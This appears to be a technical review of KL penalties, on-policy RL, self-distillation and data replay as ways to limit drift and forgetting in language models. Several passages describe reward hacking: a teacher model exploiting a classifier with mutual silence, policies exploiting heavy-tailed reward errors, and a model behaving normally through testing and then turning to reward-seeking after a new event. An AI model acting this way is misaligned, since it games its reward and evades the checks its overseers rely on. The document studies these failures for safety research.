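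The proof applies the ln(1/p) calculation. For every program that predicts the trusted people, there is a slightly longer one that makes identical predictions until the event occurs and predicts reward-seeking behaviour afterwards. If the extra instructions take D bits, the longer program starts with at least 2⁻ᴰ times the weight of the shorter one. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because both programs predict it equally well. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2⁻ᴰ, and switching to that behaviour adds at most about D × ln 2 nats of KL divergence. If D were 200, that would be about 139 nats over a lifetime of perhaps billions of tokens.

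More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred in it, so those that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. One reason is that the arrival of a particular time step is itself an event, and some future steps, such as step 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. A developer could therefore loosen the KL limit very little as the reference model improved.

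The theorem proves that such a policy exists within the limit, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would find it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real language models are not Solomonoff predictors, but argue that if extremely careful and open-minded reasoning has this flaw, systems that come closer to such reasoning may have it too.

### The silent teacher

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weights base model then close to the state of the art. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning changed only the teacher. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Conversations ended at 256 tokens. The teacher's reference model was Mixtral itself.

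An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. When the teacher found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built the limit into the network, so that its total KL divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation. This is 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token, well below what Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

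The teacher learned to give empty replies. If the student also replied with nothing, the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5, and the pair could collect many such rewards in one conversation. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher established this mutual silence quickly and even changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. In both cases, much of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, after which silence was the obvious continuation and added almost none.

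A KL divergence of 10 nats allows behaviour that has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from the human data than from the model of that data. But this is a guess about the training text, and web text does contain broken transcripts. The experiment also doesn't test the claim about simplicity, since silence is simple for reasons other than that it maximizes the reward.

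Doubling the conversation length to 512 tokens while keeping the total KL budget the same halved the allowance per token. Yet empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The teacher uses its budget once, to change the course of the conversation, and a longer conversation continues for longer after the change. A fall in divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a model is behaving more like its reference.

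The trained teachers were also worse at teaching than the untrained base model. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 88.7% of those with the 20-nat teacher.

### New situations in continual learning

Cohen and colleagues treat the system's life as one long episode, which fits a continually learning model better than a training run with a fixed set of prompts. Such a model will keep encountering situations that its reference model has never seen. Suppose it coordinates three hundred copies of itself running a warehouse overnight. Nobody has written text from that position, so the reference model's prediction of what a decent person would do there will be spread over many possible actions. The penalty for choosing a bad one is then smaller than in a familiar setting such as an office.

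A policy could also match the reference perfectly for months, incurring no KL penalty, and then use its whole KL budget after some new event. Tests before release would find nothing unusual. A model that learns in deployment could do this without having planned it, because its training continues after the event. It only has to be rewarded for the wrong thing in a setting where the reference gives weak guidance.

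The theorem concerns total divergence over a lifetime, and a useful continual learner could hardly stay within a tight limit on that total. A model that writes a million responses with an average divergence of 0.01 nats per response, tiny by current standards, has accumulated 10,000 nats. Developers could retrain the reference on data from the new settings to make it less uncertain. But if the learning model produced most of that data, the reference would come to imitate the model it was supposed to constrain.

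How serious this problem is depends on how well language models extend human behaviour to new cases. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader argued that if past rewards are a good guide to rewards in a new situation, past normal behaviour is probably a good guide to normal behaviour there too. The theorem can't settle this because it covers the worst policy within the KL limit. The silent teacher example is a warning, but a conversation between a teacher and a student is hardly a new situation.

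### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The silent teacher's reward could never exceed 1 per reply. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes another way a KL penalty can fail, which arises when rewards have no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose the reward of the reference model's responses has this property, with a probability of 1/t³ of exceeding t. A new model could write responses worth more than 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behave as before. These responses add at least 10 to its average reward. The reference writes them one time in a billion, so the divergence is

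0.01 ln( 0.01/10⁻⁹ ) + 0.99 ln( 0.99/(1 − 10⁻⁹) ) ≈ 0.15 nats.

If the model instead produces a response with a reward above a million one time in 100,000, its average reward still rises by at least 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. The more extreme the responses, the less divergence is needed for the same gain. If the probability of a reward above t were exp(−t) instead, raising the average reward by 10 would require a divergence of at least 7.6 nats, however the model changed its responses.

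Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the extreme values come from errors in the reward, and true quality is not heavy-tailed, that policy may be no better than the reference. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalty works, and relaxing it keeps improving the results. They think independence probably fails in practice, because responses that exploit errors tend to be bad in other ways.

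They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for adversarial text and found nothing dangerous. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Low-divergence policies of this kind are also only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may well produce a policy from another family.

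This failure seems unlikely with today's reward models, and it can't occur when the reward is whether code passes its tests. It could matter more for models that learn on the job from real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. A developer could cap the reward, but the agent would then have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

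Replacing KL with Rényi divergence may help, because it penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, and prove that a fixed Rényi limit bounds how far the average reward can rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, Rényi divergence kept the training reward closer to the scores of a stronger reward model than KL did. They had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially, because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

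But Rényi divergence doesn't penalize a rare character any more than KL does. When a model restricts itself to a set of responses with probability p, every response in it becomes 1/p times as likely, so the Rényi divergence is ln(1/p), the same as the KL divergence. Some other measures are worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtraction, only reward-maximizing actions would become more likely, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted people. A limit on KL at least guarantees that whatever is impossible for the reference stays impossible.

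### Better rewards and more cautious references

A KL penalty makes a large difference when a reward model has ordinary flaws. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, with and without the penalty. They used a larger language model to judge how often its summaries were better than human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Divergence from the reference |
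|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty ruined the summaries. The pessimistic reward model is meant to prevent this. It starts as an ordinary reward model, which is used to pick the highest-scoring of 64 responses to a prompt. Further training lowers that response's score relative to a typical response, while the model must still predict the human preferences in its dataset. Responses that the model had overrated lose their advantage, and a developer can then optimize against the reward model without a KL penalty.

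The penalty may therefore be unnecessary for summaries, but the advantage over the ordinary method is tiny, 40.8% against 40.2%, and Xu and colleagues tested only small models on two tasks. Their guarantee also applies only to policies that the preference data covers, so it is weakest in the new situations that worry Cohen and colleagues. A better reward can replace the penalty as protection against bad summaries, but it does not keep a model near its pretraining. The best pessimistic model ended up 114 nats from its reference.

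Dandapanthula and colleagues correct the flawed judge by asking experts to label responses from a model already optimized against it, rather than typical responses. They sample the model's rarer responses with extra weight. On the trivia questions, 256 of these labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%, while 256 labels on the original model's answers left it above 33%. The share of clinical notes with three or more invented vital signs fell to 1.0%. A company could repeat this process as a continually learning model is given new work, though each round would need more expert time.

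Cohen and colleagues would change the reference model instead. They propose keeping a set of models that are all plausible given the data, and giving each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give "send the payment" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and "wait" the remainder. The lowest values are 0.6 and 0.1, which sum to 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the set includes the true model of the trusted people, no action gets a higher probability than they would give it. Any limit on divergence from this reference then also holds for divergence from the people.

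Nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model. In theory, the model asks for help less often over time, but one that kept moving into new kinds of work would presumably keep asking. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that people can recognize that a system has cured malaria without being able to do it themselves. A reference that allows only what people might have done would rule out many of the steps to a cure, however well it was computed. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and expect their approach to give decent superhuman performance but not the best that such a system could achieve.

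## How training on a model's own outputs limits drift without a penalty

RL often keeps a language model close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. On-policy RL can only raise the probability of responses the model has just written, so it reinforces behaviour the model already shows. Supervised fine-tuning can raise the probability of any text, including text the model would almost never have produced.

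### Why RL tends to find nearby solutions

Suppose a model gives a short correct solution to a maths problem 10% of the time, a long correct solution 30% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. An idealized form of RL samples responses, discards the wrong ones and fits the model to the rest. The new model gives the short solution 25% of the time and the long one 75%. Its divergence from the starting model, calculated as in the earlier con man example, is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. No other model that always answers correctly is closer to the starting model.

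If the developer instead fine-tunes the model on a textbook of short solutions, a model that fits it perfectly diverges from the original by ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. If the textbook uses a notation that the original would have chosen one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats. All three models get every answer right and so earn the same reward, but the way RL searches favours the one closest to the original.

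Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, under certain assumptions, RL with rewards that record only success or failure converges to the always-successful model with the smallest KL(new, start). The proof assumes that the set of available models has a geometry that neural networks generally lack, so the result explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a real training run will follow it.

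Among models that always earn the reward, the one closest to the starting model may still behave badly. If only flattery earns the reward, this model flatters every time, even if the starting model rarely did, and without a penalty nothing stops the training before that point. On-policy training limits incidental changes, such as a switch of notation, but not changes that the reward favours.

### The experiments in *RL's Razor*

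Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open-weights assistant, to solve maths problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator. None of the RL runs on these models used a KL penalty.

The researchers measured forgetting in the language model with six benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, TruthfulQA for popular misconceptions, MMLU for academic knowledge, IFEval for following exact instructions, and HumanEval for programming. They tested whether the robot could still open and close drawers. Models trained more gently forget less but also learn less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach.

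The benchmark scores hardly changed as RL raised accuracy on the new task, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most sharply in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the benchmarks. The supervised maths solutions came from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, so the small model was learning R1's way of writing along with the maths. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the original model. On a scale where 1 means the same structure, the similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

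They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, using a toy experiment that needed little enough compute to run hundreds of times. They first trained a small network on two tasks together. It had to classify pictures of clothing and, when shown a handwritten digit, name any digit with the same parity (even or odd). For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 6 and 8 also counted as correct. They then trained the network further on only the digits and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

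Different sets of correct labels led to different amounts of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL(start, new), measured on the digits, and found that a single curve accounted for 96% of the variation across runs (R² = 0.96). KL in the other direction gave an R² of 0.93, and measures of how far the weights had moved gave 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, the R² for KL(start, new) was 0.71.

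If KL explains forgetting, supervised training on the correct labels nearest to the starting network's outputs should do at least as well as RL. Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate these "oracle" labels exactly in their toy task. For a picture of a 4, they are the starting network's probabilities for the even digits, rescaled to sum to one. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. Training a fresh copy on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off. So RL's advantage came from the distribution the network learned, which supervised training could reproduce.

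### Agreement on the data, disagreement about KL

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of the oracle is to sample answers from the starting model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B this way on general knowledge questions. Its average score on other tests fell by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 points with RL.

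Supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers moved the model much further from its start than RL did, with a measured divergence of 39.3 against 4.1, even though the target those answers define is close to the starting model. This is probably because the model trained repeatedly on a small, fixed set of samples at a high learning rate. A lower rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the new task. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the training prompts brought forgetting close to RL's low level, and it takes less compute than sampling at every step.

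Their main comparison covered four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Countdown, one of the training tasks, the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Supervised training on a larger model's answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's Countdown accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on the other tests, which included two safety benchmarks, by 36.4 points. RL raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points, and the other scores rose slightly. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, the model's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before either kind of training, 0.0% after supervised training and 42.0% after RL.

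Both studies conclude that on-policy data is the main reason RL forgets less than supervised training. Chen and colleagues ran RL with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, and found similar trade-offs except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether RL forgets less because it lowers the probability of wrong answers. A version that only reinforced correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as supervised training.

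They disagree about how well KL on the new task predicts forgetting. Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line, well below the 0.71 that *RL's Razor* reports for a curve. Some of their individual results go against the prediction:

| Model and training | New task | KL(start, new) | Drop on other tests |
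|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, its own correct answers | General knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| Llama 1B, a larger model's answers | General knowledge | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, its own correct answers | General knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Llama 1B, RL | Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 points |

The RL run on Countdown had more than twenty times the divergence of the Qwen run and lost nothing. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) also found an unreliable link between divergence and forgetting in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. After training on news, larger divergences went with more forgetting, but after training on biomedical text, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so the reversal may be noise.

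KL on the new task can miss forgetting because, like a KL penalty, it covers only the training prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that uses the divergence on the old task instead:

change in average reward on the old task ≤ B √(H D / 2),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the average KL(old, new) per token on the old task's prompts. The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, responses of 500 tokens and D = 0.01 nats, it allows a change of 1.58, which is more than the reward could possibly change. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10 percentage points, D would have to be below 0.00004 nats per token.

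KL on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign, but a low value doesn't prove that little has changed elsewhere. Besides the source of the data, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) lists model capacity, dataset size and the learning rates of both pretraining and fine-tuning as influences on forgetting.

### Learning from demonstrations and documents

RL needs a reward, but much of what a deployed model might learn comes as worked examples or plain text. Self-distillation turns these into on-policy training by using the model as its own teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a question and an expert's demonstration, but gives the student only the question. The student writes a response, and at each token the update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

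This works if seeing the demonstration makes the model much better at the task but otherwise changes it little. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without the demonstration and all of them with it. The teacher, which is the model shown the demonstration, diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The 0.68 figure is for the teacher, not for the student after training.

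The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its pretraining data ended. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that needed the facts only indirectly, the figures were 98% and 80%. When they trained one model on three skills in a row, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but lost them with fine-tuning. Self-distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning, and it did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to make good use of the demonstrations.

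The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher drifts with the student, much as a moving reference does in a KL penalty. Large changes of style are also hard to make with this method. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found it hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning.

Padmanabhan and colleagues' version of context distillation for documents uses a frozen teacher. Suppose a news report describes a mayor's resignation and its last sentence names the successor. The teacher gets the whole report, and the student gets only the last sentence. Training makes the student's probabilities for that sentence match the teacher's, so the student has to learn the missing context. The target is the model's own probabilities, although the method isn't strictly on-policy because the sentence comes from the document.

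For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a collection of 5,000 invented news items, the scores were:

| Training | New facts | Maths | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 49.9% | 80.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.9% | 24.5% | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40.1% | 27.6% | 69.8% |
| Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate | 36.3% | 45.2% | 76.7% |
| Context distillation | 44.2% | 44.3% | 77.7% |

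The KL penalty helped little with maths, and a lower learning rate alone prevented most of the forgetting. Context distillation taught the model more new facts with about the same loss.

Fine-tuning mostly damaged the abilities that post-training had added. Across the benchmarks, an ability's gain from post-training correlated with its later loss at between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and at 0.56 for the fourth. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on documents moves a model back toward its pretrained behaviour. If so, a method that prevents this kind of forgetting preserves the post-trained assistant and may even keep the model further from its base model. Benchmark scores don't measure whether the fine-tuned model's writing also became more like human text.

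Self-distillation can also damage a model's reasoning. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied it to five models that reason at length before answering, using a teacher that saw the full solution to each maths problem. All five did worse on competition maths. The smallest fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the least affected lost 0.8 points. The smallest model improved to 39.2% when its teacher was instead a larger model that had not seen the solution, so on-policy training was not itself the cause.

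Because the teacher is given the solution, it assigns low probability to words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to use them less and checks its work less. The trained models did as well as before or better when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and did worse only when longer answers were allowed. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm. This may explain why Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had seen a reasoning model improve from 31.2% to 43.7% on medical questions, since the demonstrations in that experiment contained no reasoning.

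### Longer training and several tasks in a row

Models trained with on-policy RL can forget even when the task never changes. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained models on fixed sets of problems and compared each model's final accuracy on each test problem with its best accuracy on that problem during training. On competition maths, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 28.2 points in total by this measure but lost 17.5 of them by the end.

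GRPO grades each answer relative to the others sampled for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all the sampled answers are wrong. If training on other problems makes a correct solution too rare to appear in the sample, RL can't bring it back, because RL trains only on the model's own outputs, the same restriction that keeps it near its starting point. On maths and coding, RL also reduced the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts, so it did not keep the variety of correct solutions that the idealized calculation predicts.

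Adding correct solutions from earlier in the same run cut the 8-billion-parameter model's loss from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised its final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. In maths, a KL penalty protected the model less well. A penalty toward the starting model can't preserve a skill the model learned later.

Luo and colleagues tested a longer sequence, training models that read both images and text on five tasks in turn, from medical questions to financial charts. They chose recent datasets that were unfamiliar to the models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy just after each task was 59.3% with GRPO and 62.8% with supervised training. By the end of the sequence, these averages had fallen to 48.5% and 40.3%. On eleven general benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, the GRPO model 53.1% and the supervised model 44.9%. A KL penalty on the current task reduced learning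 at all three model sizes and did not consistently improve the final scores.

RL still caused less forgetting than supervised training, but far more than in the earlier studies, possibly because the tasks were unfamiliar. In a simple simulation, Chen and colleagues found that RL also begins to cause forgetting when the new behaviour is far from anything the starting model does. By contrast, robot-control models trained by RL on one task after another forgot little in *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), though removing any one of several contributing factors brought the forgetting back.

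In a sequence of tasks, on-policy training favours solutions near the model as it was at the start of each task, but nothing draws the model back toward its original version. Small changes can therefore add up, as they do with a moving reference. These experiments provide little evidence of how far the model could drift this way, because most used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and no sequence of language tasks had more than five. They also measured forgetting almost entirely with tests of ability. Chen and colleagues' safety and chat tests come closest to measuring character, but they ran those tests after training on a single task.

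## Replaying pretraining data

Replay supplies the pull back toward the original model that on-policy training lacks, because part of every update comes from old text. That text can be documents from pretraining or an imitation of them. If p is its share of the training data, the combined loss is

L = (1 − p) L_new + p L_old,

where L_new is the average loss on the new data and L_old is the average next-token loss on the old text. In RL, the reward objective with its sign reversed takes the place of L_new.

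### How old text pulls the weights back

Each update moves the weights in the direction that lowers L. At first the model predicts the old text about as well as it can, so L_old is nearly flat and the new data determines almost the whole update. Once learning the new data starts to worsen those predictions, L_old rises and its slope steepens, so the replayed text moves the weights back toward values that predict the old text well.

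For a model with a single weight w, an old loss of w²/2 and a new loss of (w − 1)²/2, a 5% share of replay prevents only 5% of the change. If p is the share of replay, the combined loss is lowest at w = 1 − p, so 5% replay leaves the weight at 0.95 instead of 1.

Now suppose the model has two weights, u and w, which both start at 0. The old loss is u²/2 and the new loss is (u + w − 1)²/2. Without replay, training moves both weights to 0.5, and the old loss rises to 0.125. With any amount of replay, the combined loss is lowest at u = 0 and w = 1. Both losses are zero there because the model fits the new text using only w, which doesn't affect the old loss. A smaller share of replay only makes training take longer to reach that point. Small shares can presumably work well in language models because these models have billions of weights.

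If a deployed model learns from N new tokens a day, a replay share of p requires N × p/(1 − p) old ones. For a billion new tokens a day, the budget is:

| Replay share | Old tokens per day | Extra training | Old tokens per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 1% | 3.7 billion |
| 5% | 53 million | 5% | 19 billion |
| 25% | 333 million | 33% | 122 billion |

Replay adds proportionally less compute in RL, because the model has to generate its new text before training on it, while the old text already exists. But even the largest amount of replay considered here covers little of the original data. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), and a year of replay at 25% would revisit less than 1% of a corpus that size. Replay would include common kinds of text every day but would probably never repeat any particular rare document.

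### InstructGPT's pretraining term

OpenAI added replay to RL in 2022 for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. RL had made the models better at following instructions but worse than GPT-3, their base model, on several public language tests. To repair this, the researchers extended the usual objective:

J = average of r(x, y) − β KL(model, reference) + γ × average of ln π(z).

Here z is a passage from the pretraining data, π(z) is the probability the model being trained gives it, and γ sets the strength of the new term.

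The pretraining term reduced the drops in performance on all the tests, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading-comprehension tests. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, lowering the reward considerably and never fully restoring the reading scores. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave similar results. A penalty toward the base model thus failed to preserve some of its abilities, probably because the penalty covered only the prompts used in RL, while the pretraining term also covered ordinary documents. Adding the pretraining term made little difference to how human raters judged the assistant's replies.

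Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists this term among tools that developers added to stabilize one system and mostly removed in the next generation. But according to a summary of *Kimi K2*, Moonshot added a similar term to that model's RL, computed on hand-selected, high-quality samples, to keep the model from forgetting them. Such a selection preserves what the developer thinks is worth keeping, which is much narrower than the range of human writing.

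### How much replay is enough

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, including emails, court opinions and computer code, with replay shares from 0 to 5%. They conclude that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting of the pretraining data, at almost no cost to the new learning. Their formula for the rise in loss on pretraining text is

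A Dᵇ / ((1 + Bp) N)ᵃ + E,

where D is the number of distinct new tokens and N the number of parameters. They fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text.

In this formula, replay has the same effect on forgetting as a larger model. For scientific papers, B is 544 and a is 0.74, so 1% replay is equivalent to making the model 6.4 times larger and cuts the first term by 75%. The cut is 96% for maths exercises, which are very unlike the pretraining data, and 51% for Wikipedia, which resembles it.

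The 1% rule may not hold in continual learning, because forgetting also grows with the amount of new data. For scientific papers, the exponent b is 0.30, so a hundred times as much new text causes about four times as much forgetting. The largest dataset in these experiments had 30 million tokens, which a model learning from a billion tokens a day would pass in 43 minutes.

Replay also needs spare capacity in the model. Estimates cited in *Forgetting in Language Models* put a language model's capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or at most 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. The researchers pretrained models of that size on English mixed with some Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish with replay. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter was already near its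 capacity, and its Spanish improved only as its English got worse. Changing the strength of the replay only shifted the balance between the two languages.

The two-weight model has spare capacity in this sense, unlike the one-weight model. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and was pretrained on about 16 tokens per parameter, so a billion new tokens a day would add only 0.4 per parameter in a year. If results from such tiny models carry over, the largest systems are far from their capacity limit. Small models that developers train for a very long time to make them good but cheap to run are much closer to it, with some trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

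### Effects on the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can improve performance on the new task, although developers usually think of it as a sacrifice they make to protect old abilities. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target subject (maths, code or instruction following) and the rest from general web text. The ordinary schedule put all the target data last, and the replay schedule moved some of the web text into that final stage.

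They measured the benefit as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much target data the ordinary schedule would need to reach the same loss. Replay during fine-tuning improved data efficiency by a factor of 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for maths and 1.09 for code. In a second set-up, which treated all of training as one continuous run, the factors were 2.06, 1.85 and 1.53.

They offer two possible explanations for why replay helps. It slightly reduces an instability in the first steps of fine-tuning, and it may keep the model from overfitting a small dataset. If the second explanation is right, replay should be most useful when new examples are scarce, as when a model learns the procedures of a single law firm. There is less reason to expect a benefit when a model learns one kind of work from billions of tokens.

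The gains carried over to larger models. With Llama 3.1 8B, replay raised accuracy on a web-navigation task by up to 4.5 points, from a baseline of 32.9%, and accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2 points. Kotha and Liang were interested only in the new tasks, so these results don't measure how much the models forgot.

Replay can protect what a model learned in pretraining, but it can't replace early exposure to a subject. When Kotha and Liang also moved some of the instruction-following data into the first stage of training, data efficiency rose from 2.06 to 4.80 times the baseline. Similarly, a model trained on symbolic music throughout pretraining predicts it better after fine-tuning than one trained on it only during fine-tuning, and replay shares of 10% or 20% don't close the gap. This limit matters for deployed models because much of what they have to learn, such as last month's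 changes to a company's software, did not exist during their pretraining.

### Reducing forgetting without old text

Part of the forgetting that replay repairs may come from a detail of the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained several models on Korean text and looked for the weights that had made them worse at English and code. Much of the damage was in the output embeddings (the final layer's list of numbers for each token) of tokens that rarely or never appeared in the Korean text.

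At every position in a document, training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. An English word that never occurs in the new text is therefore always pushed down. Each push is minute, but Adam, a standard optimizer, divides it by the typical size of recent pushes on the same weight:

change = −(learning rate) × m / (s + ε),

where m is the running average of the gradient, s is its typical size, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If the pushes all go the same way, m and s are about equal in size. With s = 5 × 10⁻⁸, the weight moves by 83% of the full learning rate, however small the original push was.

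Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only, which reduces that 83% to 0.05%. The change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. New learning stayed within the normal variation between runs, although in one setting two of six runs benefited little and learned less. In an eighth setting, the smallest model broke down at its usual learning rate, and the method didn't help until Han and colleagues lowered the rate.

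They also combined the method with 1% replay:

| Model learning Korean | Replay alone | Higher ε alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% less forgetting | 70% less | 80% less |
| OLMo-2-1B | 38% less forgetting | 43% less | 74% less |

One per cent replay reduced forgetting here but fell far short of preventing it, so the rule Bethune and colleagues propose depends on the model, the data and the learning rate.

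The optimizer change helps most when the new text uses a different vocabulary. It removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting when the models trained on instructions in ordinary English, because most of the damage was elsewhere in the network. An assistant that learns from English-language office work would probably be closer to this case. The method also depends on how Adam scales its updates, and Han and colleagues exclude Muon, a newer optimizer. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon.

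### Human text, the model's own samples and assistant examples

The effect of replay depends on the data the developer uses. Replaying human text with the ordinary next-token loss trains the model to predict the writing itself, so the model keeps its broad knowledge and its ability to continue many kinds of document, including unpleasant ones. But a developer who builds on another company's model often doesn't have the original corpus, and replaying a substitute can do harm.

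*Forgetting in Language Models* fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so the paper replayed text from the open OLMo 3 corpus instead. With the next-token loss, the model forgot more with replay than without it, possibly because it had two new kinds of text to learn.

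Penalizing KL(old model, new model) on the same OLMo text, instead of training the model to predict it, prevented almost all the forgetting. Unlike the usual KL penalty in RL, this one covers text outside the new task and discourages the model from assigning low probability to continuations that were likely under the old model. But it preserves the old model's predictions about human text, including the wrong ones, rather than moving them closer to the text itself.

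A language model can also generate its own replay text. Even after assistant training, the same Llama model produced the title of a medical trial, a passage on the origins of Cinderella and some Python code when given only the marker that begins a document. With the KL penalty, these samples worked as well as the OLMo text. They reflect only what the model retains from pretraining, so they can't restore anything it has already lost.

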